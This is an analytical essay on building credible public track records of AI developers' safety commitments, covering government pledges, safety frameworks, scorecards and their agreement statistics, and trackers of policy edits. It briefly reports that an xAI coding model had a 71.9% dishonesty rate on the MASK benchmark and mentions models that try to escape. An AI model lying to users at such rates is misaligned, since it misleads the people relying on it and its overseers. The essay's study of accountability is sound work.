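# Designing Credible Public Track Records for AI Developers' Commitments

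## What AI developers promise and what a public record of it must do

AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, make many public promises. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They make some of these promises to governments, some in their own policies, and some in essays under an executive's name. For most of these promises, no regulator checks whether the company did what it said. In the last few years, researchers and campaigners have started checking by collecting the promises and comparing them with what the companies did.

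A commitment is a public statement by a developer that it will or will not do something, and others can hold the developer to it. A track record is a public, dated list of commitments with a ruling and evidence for each. The tracker is the person or body that keeps the list, and is never the company being judged. Credit bureaus, fact-checkers and online marketplaces keep similar records and have faced many of the same problems.

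### Pledges to governments

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), listed the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That September the White House (2023) announced eight more companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

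The commitments vary widely in how far anyone could check them. In the sixth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agree to publish a report for every significant new model they release, covering the safety evaluations they ran and the model's significant limitations. Anyone can check whether such a report exists. In the eighth, companies agree to support AI work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that commitment. The companies and the White House also did not settle who would do the checking. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

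The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are also voluntary but more specific. Each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, requires each signatory to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If no safeguard can keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text also states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and pledges rarely give a tracker more help than that.

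Other clauses reduce that help. Signatories set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approaches if they explain why publicly. The most serious promise in the text therefore depends on a threshold that the company sets and can later change. Signatories may also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

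The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is the hardest to use in a public record because statements like "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly" name neither a company nor an action. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, published the principles on 4 December 2026, after confidential discussions that began when King Charles III met AI leaders in Scotland in September. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten.

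It is not clear which companies, if any, have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only participants who contributed, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. In the Ditchley announcement, George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, welcomes the principles and says that those who build AI have a responsibility to let safety set the pace and to keep people in control, but he does not say that OpenAI will follow the principles. Some of the detail could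 still be useful to a tracker. Faisal describes a rule that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human, and a company could visibly break that rule. But the tracker would first have to ask each company in writing whether it accepts the rule as its own promise.

### Companies' own frameworks and executives' statements

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is an example of such a promise. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at that level, and the rating obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards.

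The promise has the form "if we find this, we will do that". AI Lab Watch, a website with a scorecard of AI companies and a page listing their commitments, recommends this form because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company that doubts the danger can still commit to act on a warning sign. A tracker has to check both whether the company judged honestly if the trigger had occurred and whether the safeguards followed. A company that never declares a threshold met never has to apply the safeguards. OpenAI did declare a threshold met, somewhat against its own interest, which counts in its favour.

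Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the Dumfries House Principles are themselves still voluntary, although a company covered by SB 53 now has a legal duty to do part of what it promised in Seoul. The accord that major developers reached with the White House in September 2026 falls between voluntary and legally binding. It has deadlines but, as LaCasse notes, no known penalty for missing them.

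Executives' statements usually have no law of this kind behind them, and often they are not commitments. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", superintelligence being AI far more capable than humans, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, took this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the wording supports him, since neither principle commits OpenAI to doing anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, presented the essay as a call for AI companies to agree on limits together, and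 a tracker should likewise record it as a proposal. If OpenAI later passed a threshold without showing its safeguards, critics could fairly call the company inconsistent but could not say it had broken a promise.

Companies sometimes distinguish aspirations from commitments themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks) as an "aspirational north star". AI Lab Watch asks companies to separate plans from binding commitments in this way. A tracker that scores aspirations as promises will eventually report that a company broke a commitment it never made.

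### The six parts of a track record

A track record has six parts: the exact text and date of the promise, the test for whether it was kept, the evidence, the ruling, the appeal, and how others use the result. Of the eight White House commitments, the one to publish a report on each significant release is a good example to apply these parts to because it looks the easiest to check.

The tracker's maintainers start by saving their own copy of each commitment's full text and date, since companies edit their web pages. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not settle whether one state's law would end a promise made to the federal government. The maintainers therefore have to choose an interpretation and publish it before they judge any company. If a company withdraws, replaces or stops mentioning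 a promise before anyone could judge whether it was kept, the record should show the commitment as lapsed.

The White House text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is in scope. If it means the day of release, only a model more powerful than all its rivals is in scope, and a company that stays in third place never has to publish a report. The examples make the July 2023 reading more likely, but a company could argue for the other one. It is also unclear whether a cheaper version of an existing model counts as a "significant" release.

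The usual remedy is to break the commitment into indicators, which are narrow questions that a scorer can usually answer yes or no. Did the company publish a report on this model? Does the report include results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave? *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies this way using a detailed rubric, and the average score was just over half. It also makes a recommendation to governments about commitments that leave too much unspecified. If nobody can write a fair question for a commitment, the tracker should mark it as untestable.

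Outsiders can easily check whether a report exists, but it is much harder for them to establish whether the company ran the tests it describes or left out a bad result. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. Companies can also give outside assessors access to their systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within, under protocols that cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Assessors with such access could check promises that outsiders have almost no way to judge, such as the 2023 pledge to limit which staff can get at model weights, though they depend on the company to let them in.

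The ruling is the tracker's decision that a promise is kept, broken, lapsed or untestable. Even a promise with a clear test can be hard to classify, as the Seoul promise to publish a framework was. The evaluation organisation METR keeps an index of the results, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it listed published frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories and none from four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put the other two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. To rule on these two, a tracker would need to check the promise's wording, which requires a framework "focused on severe risks". By METR's account, IBM's document is not such a framework, so IBM broke the promise. The ruling on Samsung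 depends on what its framework contains. The promise also had a deadline, so the tracker needs each framework's publication date to avoid crediting a company that published months late.

Companies should be able to appeal a ruling because they often have facts that the tracker lacks. For example, a report may exist under another title, or a model may have gone only to a few research partners. Critics who find a ruling too soft should be able to appeal too. Adjudication, the procedure that settles these disagreements, needs a decision-maker other than the original scorer and a time limit. Without the limit, a company can keep an unwelcome ruling in dispute until people lose interest.

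Finally, somebody has to use the ruling and act differently because of it, whether a customer choosing a supplier, a legislator drafting a bill or an engineer weighing a job offer. Thesis9 defends the Dumfries House Principles on the grounds that campaigners, journalists and regulators now have a text to point to, even though no body checks compliance. METR warns readers not to take a place in its index as an endorsement of what a framework contains. The warning is sensible, because a reader in a hurry will assume that a published framework is a good one.

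### Three standards

A track record must first be accurate, and two rates measure its accuracy. The hit rate is the share of real breaches that the tracker marks as breaches. The false-alarm rate is the share of kept commitments that the tracker wrongly marks as breaches. Outsiders seldom know the truth well enough to calculate either rate, so trackers often report coder agreement instead, which is how often two people independently give the same item the same score. Low agreement shows that the scoring is unreliable, but two people can also agree because they apply the same bad test in the same way, so high agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

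A record resists manipulation if it stays accurate when people with a stake in it try to distort it. A company can word its promises loosely, edit them quietly, or do well on the scored items and neglect the rest. A rival can submit false complaints. A tracker's judgement can also shift in favour of those who fund, supply, threaten or staff it, which is called capture.

The remaining standard is that a recorded breach must have consequences for the company, such as the loss of customers, staff or political goodwill. Even an accurate record fails this standard if nobody reads it.

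### When a record makes it cheaper to keep a promise

A small model ties the standards together. Suppose a company saves an amount c by breaking a promise, and loses an amount L whenever the tracker records a breach against it. Write h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. If the company breaks the promise, it can expect to lose h × L. If it keeps the promise, it gives up the saving c, and it still runs the risk of a false accusation, which costs it f × L on average. A company that weighs only these amounts keeps the promise when c + f × L is less than h × L, or, rearranged, when

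c < (h − f) × L

The right-hand side is the deterrent, the largest saving from breaking a promise that the record can outweigh. In an invented example, keeping a promise costs a company $50m, a recorded breach costs it $200m, and the tracker catches 60% of real breaches. The table shows the company's position with a careful tracker and with a careless one.

| | False-alarm rate 0.1 | False-alarm rate 0.4 |
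|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of keeping the promise, c + f × L | $70m | $130m |
| Expected cost of breaking it, h × L | $120m | $120m |
| Deterrent, (h − f) × L | $100m | $40m |
| Cheaper course | Keep | Break |

Breaking the promise costs the same in both columns, but an honest company does worse with the careless tracker. It spends $50m to keep its promise and still faces a 40% chance of punishment, so it gains little from being honest.

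A tracker therefore cannot make up for poor accuracy by being severe. If it treats every doubtful case as a breach, and its hit rate rises to 0.9 and its false-alarm rate to 0.8, the deterrent falls to $20m. A commentator who says that all AI companies break all their promises has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and so has no deterrent effect, however large the audience. Greater accuracy can make up for smaller consequences, and vice versa, up to a point. The careful tracker could outweigh the $50m saving if L were above $100m, while the careless one would need L above $250m.

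False alarms probably also weaken deterrence by reducing L, the loss a company suffers from a recorded breach, which the model treats as fixed. Suppose companies break 20 promises in every 100, and both trackers catch 12 of the 20. The careful tracker also makes 8 false accusations, so 12 of its 20 accusations are right. The careless one makes 32 false accusations, so only 12 of its 44 are right. Customers and legislators who notice how often the careless tracker is wrong will start to take its recorded breaches less seriously, and companies will then lose less when it records one.

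The formula leaves out a good deal. Outsiders can only guess at c and L, and c may be very large when keeping the promise would delay a flagship model while rivals ship theirs. A company can also lower the hit rate by spending money on concealment. Companies keep promises for reasons other than money, including their employees' convictions. The formula also omits the harm to everyone else, so skipping a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons looks the same as skipping a report on bias if each saves $50m. A tracker with limited time should spend more of it on the biological weapons test.

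A tracker that records only breaches leaves out the commitments a company declined to make, which is perhaps its most awkward omission. When AI Lab Watch drew up its list, no company had committed to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, or to anything concrete on the use of external auditors. The tracker would show no breaches for a developer that had promised nothing, and would give other developers a reason to promise less next time.

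## Two scorecards of AI companies: coded pledges and expert grades

A tracker can grade AI companies only on their promises or on their conduct in general, but grading general conduct requires the graders to decide what a company ought to do. Outside groups have tried both. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored companies against the wording of the 2023 White House pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies on their general safety practices. OpenAI scored 83% on the pledges, the highest of 16 companies, while the experts gave it a C.

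### From eight pledges to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and took the wording of every indicator from the White House text. The three indicators for protecting model weights were whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They also wrote criteria for passing each indicator. Only Google and Inflection passed the one on "empowering trust and safety teams", which required a company to name such a team and show that it had the resources or authority to act.

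They scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Two of the four researchers each scored all 480 items independently, with a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole group then discussed every disagreement.

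The final scores are public, with reasons and references, so anyone can challenge an individual score. Meta, for example, had claimed to meet the pledge on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. A reader who sides with Meta can see which scores would change. But the procedure Wang and colleagues describe gives companies no chance to respond before publication, so any mistakes that only a company could spot would have remained in the published scores.

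The average score was 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Every company passed the indicator on reporting what its models can do, and such reports also serve as advertising. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

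### How far the two scorers agreed

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people who answer yes or no at random will also agree about half the time, so the raw percentage flatters them. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It requires each scorer's share of yes answers, and the final average of 53.3% can stand in for that. If both scorers had said yes at that rate but at random, they would have agreed on this share of items:

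0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.502

Kappa is then the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. By a common convention, this is "moderate" agreement, and only values above 0.6 are "substantial". The result does not depend much on the assumed rate. If both scorers had said yes only 40% of the time, kappa would be 0.49.

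This matters most for companies with similar scores. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft passed 25, 24, 23 and 22 indicators, respectively. The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven for each company. On the rough and pessimistic assumption that the group discussion settled each disputed item no better than a coin toss, the difference between two companies' totals would have a standard deviation of about two indicators. OpenAI's lead of one over Anthropic would then be meaningless, and its lead of three over Microsoft could easily be luck, but its lead of 21 over Apple could not.

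Four people discussing the evidence should do better than a coin toss, so the real noise from disputed items is probably smaller. But this test leaves out any mistakes that both scorers made in the same way. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording, which more careful scoring would not fix. With agreement at this level, a tracker should group companies into a few broad bands instead of ranking them from first to sixteenth.

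### Silence and automatic passes

Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A score of zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough published evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise. Salesforce, for instance, reported 19 internal red-teaming (adversarial testing) exercises but scored zero on internal red-teaming because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered misuse, harm to society and national security. It may have skipped those subjects or only described its tests briefly. A tracker that recorded every such zero as a broken promise would have a high false-alarm rate.

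The scoring can also miss breaches. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step towards fulfilling a promise, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are best understood as a measure of how well companies document their compliance, because they can overstate or understate compliance itself.

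Companies also passed indicators that did not apply to them. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and other ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies, including Anthropic, made no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them all four points by default. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's score, more than the gap between first place and fourth. Apple made such models and scored zero on all four indicators, so it would have scored higher on this pledge if it had made none. Without these four indicators, Anthropic's score falls from 80% to 77%, the same as Google's.

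A similar decision about Palantir probably explains why the paper gives two averages for the pledge on model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Without any points for Palantir, the companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%. The detailed table gives Palantir all three of its points by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, it is not a frontier developer. That raises the total to 11 of 48, or 22.9%. Elsewhere the paper lists Palantir among the companies with zero. Palantir's overall score is 37% or 47%, depending on which version one uses, and about 30% if one leaves out all seven indicators that do not apply to it.

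A tracker can fix this by marking such indicators as not applicable and leaving them out of the total. Doing so for all the companies would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%. A tracker could also record "no public evidence" separately from "broken", so that readers can tell a company that says nothing from one that admits it did not do something.

### Where scoring silence as zero makes sense

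The pledge study took its method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers have scored developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. The latest edition covers 13 companies, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) by CRFM, Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. In this index, a company that discloses nothing on an indicator correctly scores zero, because the researchers are measuring openness and do not have to guess what the company does in private.

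The index also documents the reasons for its scores well. The first item in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, on the methods OpenAI used to acquire training data, shows a score of zero beside OpenAI's own disclosure, which mentions public internet data, data from partners and data from users and trainers. If OpenAI disagrees with the score, it knows exactly which passage the scorers found insufficient.

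Comparisons between years are more difficult because the researchers added new indicators for 2025, made several old ones stricter, and scored some companies for the first time. The university's institute for human-centred AI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but a lower average could also come from harder indicators or a different set of companies. Showing a decline would require comparing the same companies on the same indicators.

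Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the pledge study and this index, joined Google, one of the companies the index scores, in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses the move and reports that the team had finalised all scores before he started, that he then left the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Such moves are likely to be common in a small field. A tracker should set rules for them in advance, including whether scorers may apply for jobs at a company while scoring it.

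### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index covers much more than promises. Its July 2026 edition, the fourth and latest, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans to keep control of AI more capable than people), governance, and information sharing. Some indicators concern commitments, for example, whether a company has published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Others concern safety benchmark results, the handling of serious incidents, or military work.

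Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used news reports and outside research as well as the companies' own publications. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for whole domains, each in the areas they knew, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

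| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

OpenAI's grade is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, because the institute rounds other grades down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ although it is 0.04 short of a B-. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

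A panel can judge aspects of quality that yes-or-no questions miss. In the pledge study, OpenAI and Anthropic passed all three indicators on red-teaming. But the Index reviewers gave both companies a C+ for risk assessment, partly because almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety tests. They also noted that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad internal use. A checklist can include such points only if its designers anticipate them.

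Outsiders cannot check the reviewers' judgement because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages and selected comments. They therefore cannot calculate agreement between reviewers, as they can for the pledge study. An average of C may mean that everyone gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. The comments show that reviewers sometimes read the same evidence differently. When companies had no known cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others mentioned the lack of reported cases. Confidentiality may well help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could still show how far they disagreed by publishing the individual grades without names, or at least the highest and lowest for each domain.

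The method of averaging also affects how much each indicator counts. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If the reviewers weighted indicators equally within a domain, an indicator on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. Perhaps it should, but the institute does not defend that choice in its account of the grading.

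### Can an advocacy group grade fairly?

The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent researchers and advocates on the panel share its concerns. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the Index, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that self-governance by companies is inadequate in itself.

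Strong opinions could have affected the scores on two of the ten information-sharing indicators, though such opinions do not in themselves make a grade wrong. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Index describes the statement as an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and does not mention who organised it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Future of Life Institute as the organiser, and the institute called it "our Statement on Superintelligence" in a newsletter. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed the statement.

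The institute says it includes the statement because an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint and strengthens norms of caution. In its entry on the survey, the institute doesn't say why it rewards a reply, but it explains elsewhere that the survey fills gaps in what companies disclose.

The case for counting the survey is fairly good, since the institute publishes the answers in full and they contain information nobody had before. It would be fairer, though, to credit the information itself, so that a company that puts the same facts on its own website does equally well. The case for counting the statement is weak, because the indicator rewards agreement with the institute's policy. A company can oppose a ban on superintelligence and still test its models carefully, and signing the statement involves no testing.

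Reviewers chose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel knows how much the two indicators affected the grades. Assuming that reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally gives an upper estimate. Each indicator would then make up a tenth of one domain, or a sixtieth of the overall score. The difference between an A and an F would be worth about 0.07 points on one indicator and about 0.13 points on both.

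That is far too little to explain why Anthropic beat Mistral by 2.33 points, but it could matter where scores are close. Z.ai finished 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had answered the survey and its chief executive had signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud had done neither. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, so an A for answering the survey might have kept it from failing.

The reviewers do not seem to have given the statement much weight. Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive had signed, while Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders had. The survey probably had a larger effect, because companies' answers also served as evidence in other domains. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies. The four companies that did not answer finished in the last four places. Companies with little to show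 may be less inclined to answer, but not answering also leaves the reviewers with less to credit.

Survey answers are hard to check, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. On the Seoul commitments, the Index describes Anthropic's safety framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own answer, and OpenAI's as still in progress. The difference may be real, or OpenAI may have judged itself more strictly.

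The Future of Life Institute has several safeguards against bias. It chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and left all the grading to them. It used indicators from SaferAI, a separate nonprofit, for safety frameworks, and other organisations' benchmarks for current harms. It published the evidence the reviewers saw, with links to sources, and added background on Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American disclosure habits. It kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it harder to change the questions to suit a desired result. It also gives an address for corrections, but does not describe a procedure or deadline for handling them.

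These safeguards make it unlikely that staff simply chose the grades they wanted, but they do less to address the institute's choice of questions, evidence and reviewers. A useful test would be to add a few qualified reviewers who think the danger of catastrophe is overstated and publish their grades separately. If they also ranked Anthropic near the top and Mistral near the bottom, the objection would be much weaker. A different ranking would show how much the result depends on views about catastrophic risk.

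Mistral made a more specific complaint, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit. One indicator concerns protection against fine-tuning (further training) that removes a model's safeguards, and a company can hardly prevent this once it has released the weights. But Mistral also failed on safety frameworks. It had promised in Seoul to publish one and had not done so, although releasing open weights did not prevent it from publishing one.

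### The wording of a promise and its intent

A company can do what a promise requires and still defeat its purpose. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' pledge study passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only seven passed a separate indicator on whether the forum shared information about risks, mostly through other memberships. The *OpenAI Report Card* distinguishes between a promise's wording and its purpose within a single verdict.

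The Report Card covers a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, during the company's restructuring. Under the agreement, the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new for-profit company. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition probably wrote the Report Card, though this is an inference. The Report Card mentions "our" letter of May 2026 to Attorney General Rob Bonta about the independence of OpenAI's board, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter from the coalition to Bonta on the same subject.

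The two organisations have nearly the same directors, and the memorandum required the foundation to add, within a year, one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

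This is more informative than a plain "kept" or "broken" because readers learn that OpenAI did what the text demanded and why critics remain dissatisfied. But a verdict on intent needs evidence of what the parties intended, which is disputable here. If the attorney general had wanted most directors to be independent of the company, he could have asked for more than one new director. The writers also suggest that the appointment looked like a public relations move, but that is a guess about motives and irrelevant to whether OpenAI complied. A tracker that rules on intent should quote its evidence, whether a passage in the text or a statement the parties made at the time.

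The Report Card mixes the two questions in its verdict on safety. It states that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams, but the requirement it cites is that the foundation properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee. The Report Card cites outside critics of the committee, including the Not For Private Gain coalition, which objected in November 2025 to its reliance on a handful of part-time directors. It adds that OpenAI's record this year suggests the foundation might not have met the requirement. The change to the mission and the loss of the safety teams may matter more than the committee does. But someone who reads only the verdict would assume that OpenAI had broken its agreement, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it closed the teams.

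### Why the scorecards disagree

Investors have long had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, because agencies often rate the same company very differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) identifies three causes of this disagreement. Agencies cover different subjects, measure the same subject in different ways, and give subjects different weights.

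All three causes affect the scorecards of AI companies. The Index covers military work and plans for controlling superintelligence, which the White House pledges do not include. The red-teaming results differ largely because of measurement. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had tested their models, while the Index reviewers asked how well they had done so. The scorecards' dates also differ by about a year and a half.

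Within the pledge study, a change in weights reverses the order of Google and Microsoft. Wang and colleagues' main scores count all 30 indicators equally, which puts Google ahead by 77% to 73%. They also published each company's average across the eight commitments, which gives a commitment with two indicators as much weight as one with seven. By that measure, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%. Both rankings use the same 480 scores, and nothing in the pledges gives a reason to prefer either method.

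If a tracker publishes its individual scores, readers can correct for coverage and weights by dropping the subjects they do not care about and recalculating. Differences in measurement are harder to correct because someone has to go back to the evidence. Recalculating cannot, for example, reconcile a zero with a missing score. Wang and colleagues gave a zero to companies that disclosed nothing about model-weight security, while the Future of Life Institute left spending on it out of the Index because companies so rarely disclose it.

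Scorecards are more likely to agree on narrow questions of fact. For example, neither the AI Safety Index nor METR's list of safety frameworks shows a framework from Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

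## Promises that are rewritten or dropped: AI safety policies and corporate climate targets

Both scorecards rated AI companies on what they had published by a certain date, but a company can rewrite a promise afterward. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists nine versions since September 2023. A tracker that covers only the latest version will miss any promise that Anthropic has removed.

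### Two trackers that follow promises over time

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs two trackers that deal with this problem. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker compares the sixteen signatories' actions with the text of the Seoul pledge. In February 2025, soon after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". That presumably means each fell short on at least one component, so a company with an incomplete framework would fail in the same way as a company with none. The tracker also grades each policy, although its creator told readers at the launch not to take the grades too seriously and invited feedback.

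The other tracker, Watchtower, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several recent entries on behalf of The Midas Project. In each, the project's staff compare the policy's wording with what the company did, report any explanation the company gave, and reach their own judgement. They sometimes ask the company questions first. Gallagher describes no procedure for correcting entries. In discussing a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Gallagher mentions that no independent body exists to settle such disagreements before a model's release.

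A tracker cannot rely on companies to announce policy edits. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) reports that internet platforms often change their policies with little or no direct notice to users. Software can automate much of the search for edits. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has checked 56 policy documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025, so it can date most edits to within half a day. A person still has to read each edit and decide whether it weakens a promise.

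### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety framework with a limit that anyone could check. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch's blog, quotes xAI's requirement that a system have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" to be deployed. MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Its model card, the developer's report of test results, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

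xAI also argued in the model card that the release was safe because Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses and was unlikely to be widely used as a general-purpose assistant. But the rule, as quoted, has no exception for weak or specialised models. xAI might have a better defence in the introduction to its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize". But if xAI could decide that the limit was optional after seeing a bad result, the limit would not be a promise. The fair ruling is that xAI broke its promise. It could have avoided the breach by writing an exception for coding models into the framework before the release.

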